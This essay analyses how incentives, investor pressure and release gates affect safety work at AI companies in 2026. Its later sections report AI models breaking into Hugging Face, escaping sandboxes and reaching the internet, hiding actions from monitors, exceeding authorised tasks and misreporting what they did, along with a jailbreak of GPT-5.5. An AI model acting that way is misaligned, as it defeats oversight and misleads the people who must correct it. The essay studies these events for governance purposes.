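| Senior researchers leave and beginners replace them | Rivals are hiring everyone | Departure rates among capability researchers of the same rank |
| The company disperses the team "across the organisation" | The work belongs closer to the product | A list, six months later, of who does each of the old projects |
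| Projects end without a result or a stated reason | The idea failed | Whether the researchers themselves recommended stopping |

The list of old projects is probably the most useful of these checks, and one of the easiest to do. For Mission Alignment, a page listing the seven members' names, new managers and current projects would have shown whether they really did similar work elsewhere.

Outsiders have less information, but they can watch whether a team keeps publishing, whether it advertises for researchers or for people to support launches, and how long its leaders stay. They can learn little from a single resignation, even when a bitter essay comes with it. If several people leave the same project within a few months and nobody takes it over, that is a much stronger sign that the company has stopped the work, even if the team keeps its name.

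## Pay, promotion and investor pressure

What a company pays and promotes people for also affects whether good researchers stay on safety work. If the engineers who launch models get the largest bonuses and the senior jobs, their colleagues will notice, even if the company calls safety its first priority. Economists have identified the conditions under which a strong reward for one part of a job harms another part, and much of safety work meets them.

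### Rewards when only one task is easy to measure

*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) offers a second explanation for why so many jobs pay a fixed wage. The usual one was that bonuses expose workers to bad luck. The paper adds that most jobs involve several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them well.

Suppose an engineer spends 20 hours a week improving a model and 20 hours testing it for dangerous behaviour. Her company can measure the improvements by the model's scores, but it can't tell a careful test from a careless one. It starts paying her a bonus for higher scores. She works somewhat longer, but her energy is limited, so each extra hour of improvement takes 0.8 hours from testing. The company needs both kinds of work, and the value of her week is the hours on one task multiplied by the hours on the other.

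| Bonus for higher scores | Hours improving | Hours testing | Total hours | Value of the week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 | 40 | 400 |
| Weak | 22.5 | 18 | 40.5 | 405 |
| Medium | 30 | 12 | 42 | 360 |
| Strong | 40 | 4 | 44 | 160 |

The weak bonus helps slightly because she works longer and still does most of the testing. Under the strong bonus she works hardest, but the company gets less than half of what it got with no bonus.

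The general rule is short. Let *v₁* be what another hour on the measured task is worth to the company, *v₂* the same for the unmeasured task, and *k* the hours lost from the second for each hour gained on the first. If the company can measure the first task perfectly, the best bonus per hour is:

v₁ − k·v₂

If the tasks are equally valuable and *k* is 0.8, the best bonus is a fifth of what it would be if the measured task were the whole job. If an hour of testing is worth at least 1.25 times an hour of improvement, the best bonus is zero. Luck in the measurements shrinks a positive bonus further, because workers want compensation for the risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom can therefore explain fixed wages even where an employer has good, objective measures of output.

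A company can also assign improvement and testing to different people. Two engineers who each split their time, without bonuses, together spend 40 hours on each task, which produces a value of 1,600. If one spends 44 hours only on improvement, with the strong bonus, and the other spends 40 hours only on testing, with a fixed salary, the value rises to 1,760. This is a reason to have separate safety teams, apart from any benefit of their independence.

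The company can instead keep the strong bonus and limit the measured task. If it caps improvement work at 22.5 hours a week, the engineer does 18 hours of testing, as she did under the weak bonus. Requiring testing to be complete before anyone starts the next round of improvements would work in much the same way.

All of this assumes that a safety researcher on a fixed salary tests conscientiously. Many probably do, since they chose the work because they care about it. But fixed pay gives them no added incentive to run tests that nobody wants to run.

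Paying staff for some measure of safety as well often goes wrong, for reasons that the management scholar Steven Kerr explained in his 1975 essay "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B". One of his examples was universities, which hope for good teaching but mostly reward research, because publications are easier to count. An AI company that paid staff by the number of safety tests they ran would get many quick tests. Kerr also suspected that some organisations actually want the behaviour they reward.

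### Microsoft's Secure Future Initiative

Microsoft has gone further than most technology companies in tying rewards to a declared priority. In 2023, hackers linked to China used a flaw in its cloud service to read the email of senior American officials. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel, concluded in 2024 that the intrusion had been preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. The board suggested that Microsoft delay new features until security had substantially improved.

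Microsoft began its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023 and expanded it the month after the panel's report. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, told staff to "do security" if it conflicted with another priority, and said this would sometimes mean putting it ahead of new features. This instruction is much stronger than a tie-breaking rule, because it applies even when the other work looks more valuable. But it can't be taken literally, since almost any feature creates some risk, and managers still had to decide how much risk amounted to a conflict.

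That summer Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress that a third of the individual performance part of each top executive's bonus would depend on cybersecurity for the year beginning in July 2024. In August Microsoft made security a core priority in every employee's regular reviews and told staff that neglecting it could affect promotions, raises and bonuses. By September it had the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers working on its security programme, or about 15 percent of its workforce.

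The money at stake for the top executives was modest. For the year ending June 2024, Nadella asked the board to cut his cash bonus because of the security failures, and it paid him about $5.2 million instead of $10.7 million. His total pay still rose 63 percent to $79.1 million, including about $71 million in stock. The cut was less than 7 percent of what he would otherwise have received. An executive paid mostly in stock has a much stronger reason to raise the share price than to satisfy a committee about security. The staff reviews may have mattered more, because promotion is a large part of what an ordinary engineer stands to gain.

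Microsoft's progress reports list much finished work, such as deleting millions of unused cloud accounts that intruders could have exploited. In April 2025 it reported that five of its 28 objectives were nearly complete and that 11 more had progressed significantly. By November 2025 it had moved almost all its staff to sign-in methods that resist phishing. These are real protections, but they are also the easiest tasks to count, and Holmstrom and Milgrom would expect effort to go to such tasks.

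Outside evidence is more mixed. In July 2025, hackers broke into hundreds of organisations, including the American agency that maintains nuclear weapons, through a flaw in Microsoft's document-sharing software, SharePoint, that an earlier patch had not fully fixed. The same month, ProPublica revealed that Microsoft had been using engineers in China to help maintain Defense Department systems, supervised by Americans who often lacked the skill to check their work. Microsoft stopped the practice for those systems within days. The SharePoint flaw may have been in code written long before the programme, so it isn't a fair test of the new incentives. The use of engineers in China, however, was a current business arrangement that had continued for more than a year after Nadella's instruction.

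In January 2025, the Trump administration dismissed the members of the panel whose criticism had prompted much of this, before they could check the results. Most of what is known about the programme's success therefore comes from Microsoft. The case shows that a company can assign a very large number of people to a priority when customers, Congress and a public embarrassment all press it to do so. It is unclear how much the bonuses added to that pressure.

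### Bonuses for safety

Transocean, which owned the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, tied a quarter of its executives' cash bonuses to safety. In April 2010 the rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people, nine of them Transocean employees. A year later the company told shareholders that, despite the tragedy, 2010 had been its best year ever for safety, and it paid executives about two thirds of the target for the safety part of their bonuses. After an outcry, the executives gave that money to a fund for the victims' families.

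The formula used the rate of recordable injuries and a score for how severe incidents could have been. Transocean had thousands of workers on many rigs, so a good year everywhere else could outweigh one catastrophe. BP had made a similar error at Texas City when it let injury rates count towards bonuses. But Transocean's board could override its formula if it was willing to. It had withheld all executive bonuses for 2009 after four deaths, to underline its commitment to safety.

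Many companies now tie part of their executives' pay to social goals, often under the label ESG (environmental, social and governance). In 2022 the legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita examined the S&P 100, an index of very large American companies, and found that slightly more than half used such goals in setting the chief executive's pay. They argue that the goals cover only a narrow part of what a company's workers, neighbours and customers care about, so by Holmstrom and Milgrom's logic, rewarding them can draw effort away from the rest. They also found that outsiders could almost never tell whether executives had earned the money, which makes the goals a convenient way to pay executives more.

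Adam Badawi and Robert Bartlett later found some support for the second charge. Only about 2 percent of the large companies that disclosed their results missed all their ESG targets, while 22 percent missed all their financial targets. Easy ESG targets seem a likelier explanation than executives being better at meeting social goals.

Caroline Flammer and colleagues found that S&P 500 companies that tied executive pay to social and environmental goals between 2004 and 2013 later polluted less and took a longer-term view. An international study by Shira Cohen and colleagues also found improvements in social and environmental results, but not in financial ones. Companies choose whether to adopt these goals, so the ones that do may have been about to improve anyway. Still, the findings count against the view that the bonuses are merely symbolic. Even a small bonus may work by ensuring that every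 pay review covers the subject.

For AI companies, this evidence supports bonuses for meeting requirements that somebody outside the team can check, such as closing known security holes by a set date. It doesn't support paying alignment researchers by results that nobody can yet measure. Companies could get round this by waiting until the results are clearer before settling bonuses. Since 2015, British regulators have required banks to be able to reclaim senior staff's bonuses for at least seven years, by which time a bad loan has usually come to light. An AI company could similarly hold back part of a launch bonus until the model had been in use for a few years, and cancel it after a serious incident that the team should have caught.

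### What AI companies pay for

AI companies disclose little about how they reward safety work. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have not published their criteria for research bonuses or promotions, so outsiders can't tell whether a researcher who delays a launch for a good reason gains or loses by it.

Anthropic has disclosed its top executives' pay, as companies selling shares to the public must. Dario Amodei received nearly $18 million in 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO's $18 Million Pay Was Mostly Stock And Options*. Anthropic says that most of its executives' target pay is equity earned over time, which is meant to keep them at the company and align their interests with long-term shareholder value. The performance condition on the 2026 executive awards is that the share sale goes ahead. Neither NDTV Profit's article nor Financial Express' more detailed *Anthropic IPO* mentions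 a safety target.

A safety bonus of ordinary size would hardly matter to Anthropic's founders. Gerut (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*, puts their combined wealth from the company at about $200 billion, or some $29 billion each. If the share price falls by 1 percent, each founder loses about $286 million on paper, roughly 200 times Dario Amodei's latest annual salary of $1.38 million. The founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, so the share price matters less to their own comfort, though it may matter just as much to their plans for the money.

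The staff have a large stake too. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* values all stock options outstanding at the end of June at $98.2 billion, after the cost of exercising them. That averages more than $18 million for each of the 5,300 employees Anthropic had in September, but the company has not said how unevenly the options are spread. Eligible holders could sell up to 10 percent of their shares from the first day of trading and another 35 percent once Anthropic reports its results for 2026. Many safety researchers will therefore have a personal interest in the share price early in 2027, when the company has to decide whether its next model is ready for training.

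Stock can give its holders a reason for caution as well as speed. They lose heavily if a visible disaster wrecks the company, and those who can't sell for years have reason to worry about that. In terms of the two-task model, the share price measures revenue growth well, but safety only after something has gone wrong. It hardly measures harm to people who have no connection with the company.

The people meant to oversee Anthropic's executives are paid in different ways. Financial Express reports that Neil Shah, who chairs the Long-Term Benefit Trust, receives a fixed annual fee, which is what Holmstrom and Milgrom would recommend for a job whose results are hard to measure. Outside directors are due to get $100,000 a year in cash and $325,000 in stock, so about three quarters of their basic pay will depend on the share price. The trust can choose most of the board, but the directors it chooses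 share investors' interest in the share price.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Fear of losing a job is also an incentive. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers the week before: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni were lead authors on an influential paper about monitoring AI systems by reading their written reasoning.

OpenAI accused three safety researchers it had fired of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. Korbak, one of the three, wrote that OpenAI told him it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate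 the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni, another of the three, was working with other companies to ensure AI systems can still be monitored. In an open letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees, the three said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believes they were fired for putting safety above the company's near-term interests.

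OpenAI denies this. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders wrote that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies and a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter". They said OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and would stay very forgiving of good-faith mistakes. They agreed with the letter that the whole industry should commit to keeping its models monitorable, and said OpenAI was completing contracts with outside assessors.

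OpenAI did not say what the further breach was, citing the privacy of employment matters, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. All three had criticised the industry openly while they worked there, which is some evidence for OpenAI's account. Korbak had written that he was very happy to be allowed to say how unhappy he was with much of what OpenAI did. But while OpenAI called its policies clear, the researchers complained of ["fear and unclear rules"], and people who had worked with METR for months were well placed to know whether the rules were clear in practice.

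Their complaint, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls*, points to a harm that doesn't depend on OpenAI's motives. Outside investigators rely on staff to answer questions fully. If staff can't tell which answers might lose them their jobs, the careful ones will say less, and OpenAI's new assessors will learn less. OpenAI could reduce the harm by publishing its rules for talking to assessors. It could also let an independent lawyer read the investigation file and report whether the evidence supports the stated reason, without revealing the details. Comparing this case with how OpenAI treats capability staff who share too much with a business partner would be even more informative.

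### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic listed its shares on November 19, 2026, and its prospectus is the fullest account by an AI company of how safety relates to revenue. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that risk factors fill 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages. They include the risk that models will develop too quickly for the company to put adequate safety measures in place. Lawyers write such lists partly to protect a company from lawsuits, so a warning about a danger is poor evidence of what the company will do about it, and the prospectus's description of the business is more revealing.

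Wang and Soni (2026) reviewed a draft of Anthropic's prospectus for *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* and report that it contains no figure for spending on safety. Anthropic called its safety efforts "resource-intensive" and the returns on them unclear, and said it had to divide limited funds between computing power, talent and safety. It was much more definite that new models drive customers' usage and therefore revenue, and it described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as inherent to staying at the frontier. An investor who read only this would conclude that new models bring in money and that safety is a cost with an uncertain payoff. Anthropic also said, however, that it expects the market to reward reliable and secure AI.

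By the end of September, Anthropic had committed to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure, according to Financial Express. That is more than 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate of $16.96 billion per quarter. Customers pay mostly for what they use, while many of the company's bills are fixed, so NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* lists slower growth as a threat to its ability to pay.

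Delaying a release costs much less than the revenue earned during the delay, because customers keep paying for the existing models. Six weeks of revenue at the third-quarter rate is about $7.8 billion. If a new model would have raised revenue by 10 percent, an invented figure, releasing it six weeks late would forgo about $0.8 billion. The larger danger is losing customers permanently to a rival.

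Releasing a model too soon can also be expensive. Anthropic warned that it might discover a model's abilities only after release and then have to withdraw or retrain it "at significant expense", as quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. An executive could cite that warning to defend a delay to investors.

Anthropic's legal form leaves its directors room to accept lower profits for the sake of safety. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. New shareholders also can't outvote the founders, and the company has a large cash reserve, so it doesn't need to please investors to pay next month's bills.

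Investors influence a company mainly through its share price, which affects the value of employees' stock and how cheaply the company can raise the far larger sums it has promised to spend. David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News, in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety and would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did. Five weeks later, and 11 days after listing, Anthropic decided on its own to delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei wrote of "costly delays", as Scripps News reported, but gave no figure. He had told investors that the company would hold back a model even if no specific incident forced it to, a statement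 missing from the prospectus.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent that day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Nobody has shown what caused the rise, so we can't conclude that investors welcomed the delay. The company's value had dropped from $2 trillion on its first day of trading to around $1.3 trillion, and AI shares were swinging widely. Still, the rise makes it hard to argue that investors immediately punished Anthropic for slowing down.

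A harder test will come when Anthropic has to meet analysts' quarterly forecasts. Other companies have had more injuries when they were close to such targets. Postponing the start of training hurts revenue many months later, but holding back a finished model in the last weeks of a quarter could make Anthropic miss its forecast. By then, most of the staff whose safety tests might cause the delay will own shares they are free to sell.

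## Making training and release wait for safety work

If a company won't release a model until a safety check is finished, everyone who wants the commercial benefits of an early release also wants the check finished quickly. This can lead the company to move people and chips to safety work, even if it hasn't promised that work a share of either.

### What a week is worth

Suppose a new model would bring in $50 million a week more than the one already on sale, and a safety check will delay its release by six weeks. With ten more engineers, the check would take five weeks. At $1 million a year each, ten engineers would cost about $1.2 million for six weeks, and releasing the model a week earlier would bring in an extra $50 million. Even if each engineer would otherwise have earned the company $6.6 million a year, Anthropic's average, moving them would cost about $7.6 million in lost revenue.

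If release doesn't have to wait for the safety check, the model goes on sale the same day however long the check takes. The ten engineers then bring in no revenue by speeding up the check, so a manager who wants them for a product has the better argument.

The $50 million is invented, but it is less than 4 percent of Anthropic's weekly revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The gain shrinks as more people join. If the check needs 300 engineer-weeks of work that can be divided evenly, ten more engineers are worth this much:

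| Engineers already on the check | Length of the check | Revenue from adding ten more |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6 weeks | $50 million |
| 100 | 3 weeks | $14 million |
| 200 | 1.5 weeks | $3.6 million |

Adding engineers doesn't shorten real safety checks proportionally, because some tests take a fixed time. But the manager can still compare what ten engineers would earn the company on these checks with what they would earn on other work, and the number assigned to safety work depends on how much the release is worth.

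In the earlier allocation model, competition reduced safety's share of the chips. With a gate, competition makes the safety check more urgent, because a rival's release that triples the value of each week saved also triples the value of finishing the check a week sooner.

The company gains this time only if the release is waiting for that check. If a six-week test and a four-week test run side by side, adding engineers to the shorter one saves no time. A company could also save the week, and the same $50 million, without extra engineers by dropping part of the test, so a gate has to be designed to prevent that.

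### Setting the test and judging it

A company should write the test before it knows how the model will score, and it should use several tests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test the company built after its models broke into Hugging Face. The test gave models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving them. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried this in 56 percent of the tests that simulated the original conditions, and Astra never did. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found Astra more likely than two earlier models to carry out unauthorised attacks through a target's software suppliers in simulations. Both results can be right because the tasks differed, but Astra would have passed if OpenAI's test had been the only one required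 for release.

The people who judge whether training or release can proceed are mostly company insiders. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group evaluates models and reports to the company's leaders and a board committee. Anthropic takes high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust. At Google DeepMind, internal councils approve the response when a model reaches an alert threshold. Anthropic's trust is the only one of these bodies made up of people with no financial stake in the company.

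Outside testers help only if they can test the version that customers will use. AISI's experts took six hours to find a "universal jailbreak" for GPT-5.5, a way round its safeguards that works for many kinds of request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI couldn't properly test the final version before launch, as Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) points out. That left OpenAI, which wanted to release the model, as the only judge of whether the fix worked.

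Someone needs the power to override a safety gate, because a test can be faulty and delay can be dangerous. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) calls the need for defences against other AI the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly. He is OpenAI's chief scientist, so he has an interest in that argument, but it does apply to a new model that can find security flaws before criminals do. An override should at least be public and attributed to a named person, as it was when NASA's head overruled his safety officials in 2006.

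The company must also decide what people and chips do during the wait. They probably won't be idle. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in mid-August than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, even though its largest planned training run was on hold. The hold may have had little to do with the record, because AI agents now do much of the work of running experiments. Still, holding back one model doesn't stop a company's other research, and OpenAI's researchers moved most of the chips freed from Astra to other models within a week. If a company wants the wait to benefit safety, it should decide beforehand which people and chips will move to the unfinished checks.

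### Safety cases before training

A gate can require a written argument as well as test scores. Engineers in safety-critical industries have long used such arguments, called safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines them as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The developer has to explain why the evidence supports the conclusion, so a reviewer can reject the case because of a gap in the reasoning, even if every score looks good.

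*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes such arguments for developing a model as well as for deploying it, and counts training as development. A company could therefore have to make its case before starting a large run. Nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, so the case would have to rest on other evidence. It might claim that the model can't do serious harm during training, and support this with three narrower claims:

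- The model can't reach outside networks.
- If it tries, monitors will notice and staff will stop the run in time.
- Smaller models trained in the same way have behaved well.

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October 2026, describes how the company moved training to an offline environment and had its strongest models attack the barriers. The models found ways to escape from isolated virtual computers, reach the internet and pass messages between tasks that were meant to be separate. OpenAI fixed the flaws they found before it resumed training, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

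The second claim looks weaker. Under a rule OpenAI announced in August, staff should pause any activity that triggers a top-priority alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. On September 20, a model in training got past a network filter and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes but the run didn't stop until about two and a half hours later. If this was a top-priority alert, staff took roughly two hours too long. A reviewer would have had good reason to delay the next large run until OpenAI showed in a drill that it could stop one on time.

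Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had also found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes, The Straits Times reported.

The third claim is the hardest to support. Pachocki admits that the field has no satisfactory theory of how models carry what they learn into new situations, so good behaviour in small models may not continue in larger ones. He also reports that OpenAI can rely less and less on reading its models' written reasoning. He still wants companies to build safety cases for stronger models step by step, and expects progress to depend increasingly on confidence in monitoring. For now, reviewers can demand much better evidence about whether a model can escape than about whether it would try.

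### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, is the industry's best-known policy for making training and release wait for safety work. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, an idea borrowed from the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A level 2 model might give instructions for a biological weapon, but unreliably and with no more detail than a web search. A level 3 model could significantly help someone with basic technical training make one. According to Infobae, if the safeguards for level 3 weren't ready, Anthropic had to use a stopgap such as weakening the model or postponing its launch. Anthropic also committed to pausing training if its models became too capable for it to control.

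There is some evidence that the policy affected Anthropic's safety work. The company began strengthening its safeguards before it had released any level 3 model, because it expected to need them soon. The policy also gave staff a definite question to raise before the launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Amodei delayed that launch, a decision he called painful. But Anthropic might have done some of this without a written rule, since a model that helped someone make a weapon would have been a disaster for the company too.

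Anthropic began to loosen the policy before its strictest terms applied. In 2023 it had promised to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections, and Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that it had not kept that promise. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic also said it had defined the abilities that would call for level 4. But it had not published the detailed tests for early warning signs that it had originally promised. It had disclosed the change in a marked-up document linked from its website, where few people would look.

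Companies have a legitimate reason to revise such policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares three companies' policies and finds that they allow updates as developers learn more about the risks. But these policies also set the conditions for halting work, so whoever can update a policy can remove those conditions before they force a halt.

Version 3 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause. The company would no longer stop on its own if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others continued without strong ones, this "could result in a world that is less safe" (quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). On this argument, the developer that paused would lose customers and influence,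 leaving the least careful companies to determine how fast the industry moved.

The new version also introduced Frontier Safety Roadmaps, plans for safety work that Anthropic meant to force the company to give higher priority to work that is hard to staff and fund. A roadmap can do that if executives dislike missing a published date. It is weaker than a gate because a missed date doesn't hold up a release, so the ten extra engineers in the earlier example would again bring in no revenue. Anthropic began transferring product engineers to security two months later, which fits the purpose of the roadmaps but doesn't show that they caused the transfer.

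Critics object that a promise is worth little if the company can withdraw it when it becomes hard to keep. Obsolete had already asked in 2025 what a commitment meant if Anthropic could withdraw it without public scrutiny. Anthropic also had strong rivals when it made the pledge, so competition was no surprise. If the pledge applied only when Anthropic was comfortably ahead, the company should have said so in 2023.

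Anthropic's argument is stronger for a long pause than for a short one. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a year's pause could put any of them far behind. A pause of a few weeks is much easier to survive, and both Anthropic and OpenAI chose to pause for about that long several times in 2026. Amodei now wants the law to block the training or release of dangerous models that lack matching safeguards. This is consistent with Anthropic's reasoning in February, because the law would also bind its competitors.

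### The pauses of 2026

The main decisions to wait, all between July and November, had different causes:

| What waited | What triggered it | What resumed, and when | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: some reinforcement learning, from July | The Hugging Face break-in | Most of it after two weeks; the largest run on August 28 | Apparently a fresh decision |
| OpenAI: Astra work without stricter security, from August 7 | Tests that couldn't rule out critical hacking ability | Jobs resumed as they met the new standard; release began in early September | Existing rule |
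| Anthropic: training of some unreleased models, in summer | Two incidents reported in late July | Training, after several weeks | Apparently a fresh decision |
| OpenAI: training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, from September | A model in training reached the internet | Training, on October 1 | Fresh decision |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Poor results in internal safety tests | Nothing, as OpenAI shelved the release | Internal standard |
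| Anthropic: first stage of training its next model | No incident | Planned for January | Fresh decision |

Astra is the clearest case of a company applying an existing rule. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in 2023, requires stronger safeguards during development once a model reaches a critical level of hacking ability. OpenAI slowed its work on Astra when it couldn't rule out that the model had reached that level. By the time it confirmed the rating on September 1, it had also decided that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI therefore acted on early evidence, but it judged both the danger and the safeguards itself.

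The July pause went further than that rule. OpenAI wrote in August that it needed an approach that went beyond the Preparedness Framework, which suggests that its leaders decided on much of the pause as events unfolded. They said the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. Fortune (2026) reported at the time that smaller-scale training and evaluations continued, so the pause was narrower than some headlines implied. Some small experimental runs were still on hold in September, after the largest had restarted.

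These decisions moved resources. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI had shifted some towards safety. In his September interview with Stratechery, OpenAI's president, Brockman, said that safety, security and alignment were becoming "almost the bottleneck to development". In the earlier example, an extra engineer on the check was worth so much because the check was the bottleneck. Brockman's remark suggests that he had begun to see safety work as setting the pace of everything else, though it doesn't show how many people or chips moved.

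Anthropic's summer pause is harder to assess. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the pause lasted several weeks and followed two incidents, including one in which a Claude model took unauthorised actions during an AISI test. Anthropic disclosed the pause at the end of August. There is no public estimate of its cost.

OpenAI's September pause covered more activities but lasted at most 11 days, the time between the incident and the restart of training. OpenAI used the pause to run the break-out tests that produced its evidence on containment.

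A few days into that pause, on September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had been due in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that it sometimes went beyond its authorised task without asking and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations. The original report didn't name the evaluations, according to the Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

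The new model was less likely to give up on difficult tasks, and Jain described a trade-off between that persistence and staying within limits. OpenAI therefore went without an improvement just before its annual developer conference. It could still sell GPT-6 Astra, so the cost was only the extra revenue the newer model would have earned, which OpenAI hasn't estimated. Jain spoke of a "bar", so the company seems to have had a standard. Outsiders don't know the tests or the pass marks, so they can't tell whether OpenAI would shelve another model with the same results.

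Anthropic's November decision is the only one of the six not prompted by a bad test result or an accident. Amodei called a six-week delay "substantial", and it is half the gap between companies if they are about three months apart. According to ABC News, METR had also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week delay loses about as much progress as a 12-week delay would have in 2025. The actual loss is probably less, because smaller research projects continued.

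Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models that had not met its standards, and limited internal use of another while testing it. Amodei promised to extend the training delay if the company wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. Neither ABC News nor Sambad English mentions a test for deciding whether that progress is satisfactory.

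A company can prepare better for a wait required by a rule than for one its leaders decide on at the time. A manager who knows a year ahead that a training run will need proof of containment can hire security engineers and order chips for the safety work. In a surprise pause, the manager can only borrow people from other projects. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. A company needs rules, but its leaders also need to be able to respond to dangers that no rule covers, as OpenAI's did in July.

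### Pressure on the test

A gate gives everyone waiting for the release a reason to want an easier test, and that reason grows stronger as the release becomes more valuable. The changes to Anthropic's policy show how a company can relax its terms before they cause a delay, though they don't prove that commercial pressure was the motive. OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence on the other side. The company held the model back even though it was finished, its launch was planned for the following month, and a determined executive could have called its results close enough.

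A company can reduce the pressure by setting the tests before training begins and loosening them only for later models. The people who judge the results shouldn't earn more if the model launches on time. Outside testers should have access to the final version and keep some test questions secret so that developers can't train the model to pass them. These measures don't help if the same executives can abolish the gate, so the model clause's limits on ending a compute commitment should also apply to gates.

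### Research that no release is waiting for

Making releases wait for safety work also tends to direct funding to pre-release tests over long-term research, because an engineer who finishes a test sooner earns the company money that month, while a study of how to control models five years from now doesn't speed up any current release. The pressure to finish tests can also draw researchers away from long-term studies, as Robinson's colleagues found when launches filled their time.

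But if managers expect many gates in future, some longer research projects will pay for themselves. Suppose a project costs $30 million and has a one-in-five chance of saving two weeks at each of the next five releases. At $50 million a week, its expected value is 0.2 × 2 × 5 × $50 million, or $100 million. If managers think only one of those five gates will remain in force, the expected value falls to $20 million, which is less than the project costs. So when a company often weakens its gates, its managers have less reason to fund research that would help it pass them.

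Astra is a partial example. OpenAI attributes its better behaviour to several long-running alignment projects, so research begun well before the summer helped the model meet the standard. Even durable gates don't help work on problems that no current test covers, so that work still needs its own guaranteed minimum of staff and compute.

### Gates that close too late

Three of the six waits in 2026 began only after models had done something they shouldn't have. Roon, a commentator widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, wrote in a post that Nolan quotes, "Next time let's do it proactively". Part of the problem is when companies run their safety checks. The models that broke into Hugging Face did so during an internal test, so a check before release would have come too late to prevent it.

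Coverage of internal use is still incomplete. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) applies its risk process to models released outside the company, but it covers internal models only "in some cases", where the risk is that a model evades human oversight. Many of the most serious risks now arise before release, when a model may not have finished its safety training and may have access to powerful tools.

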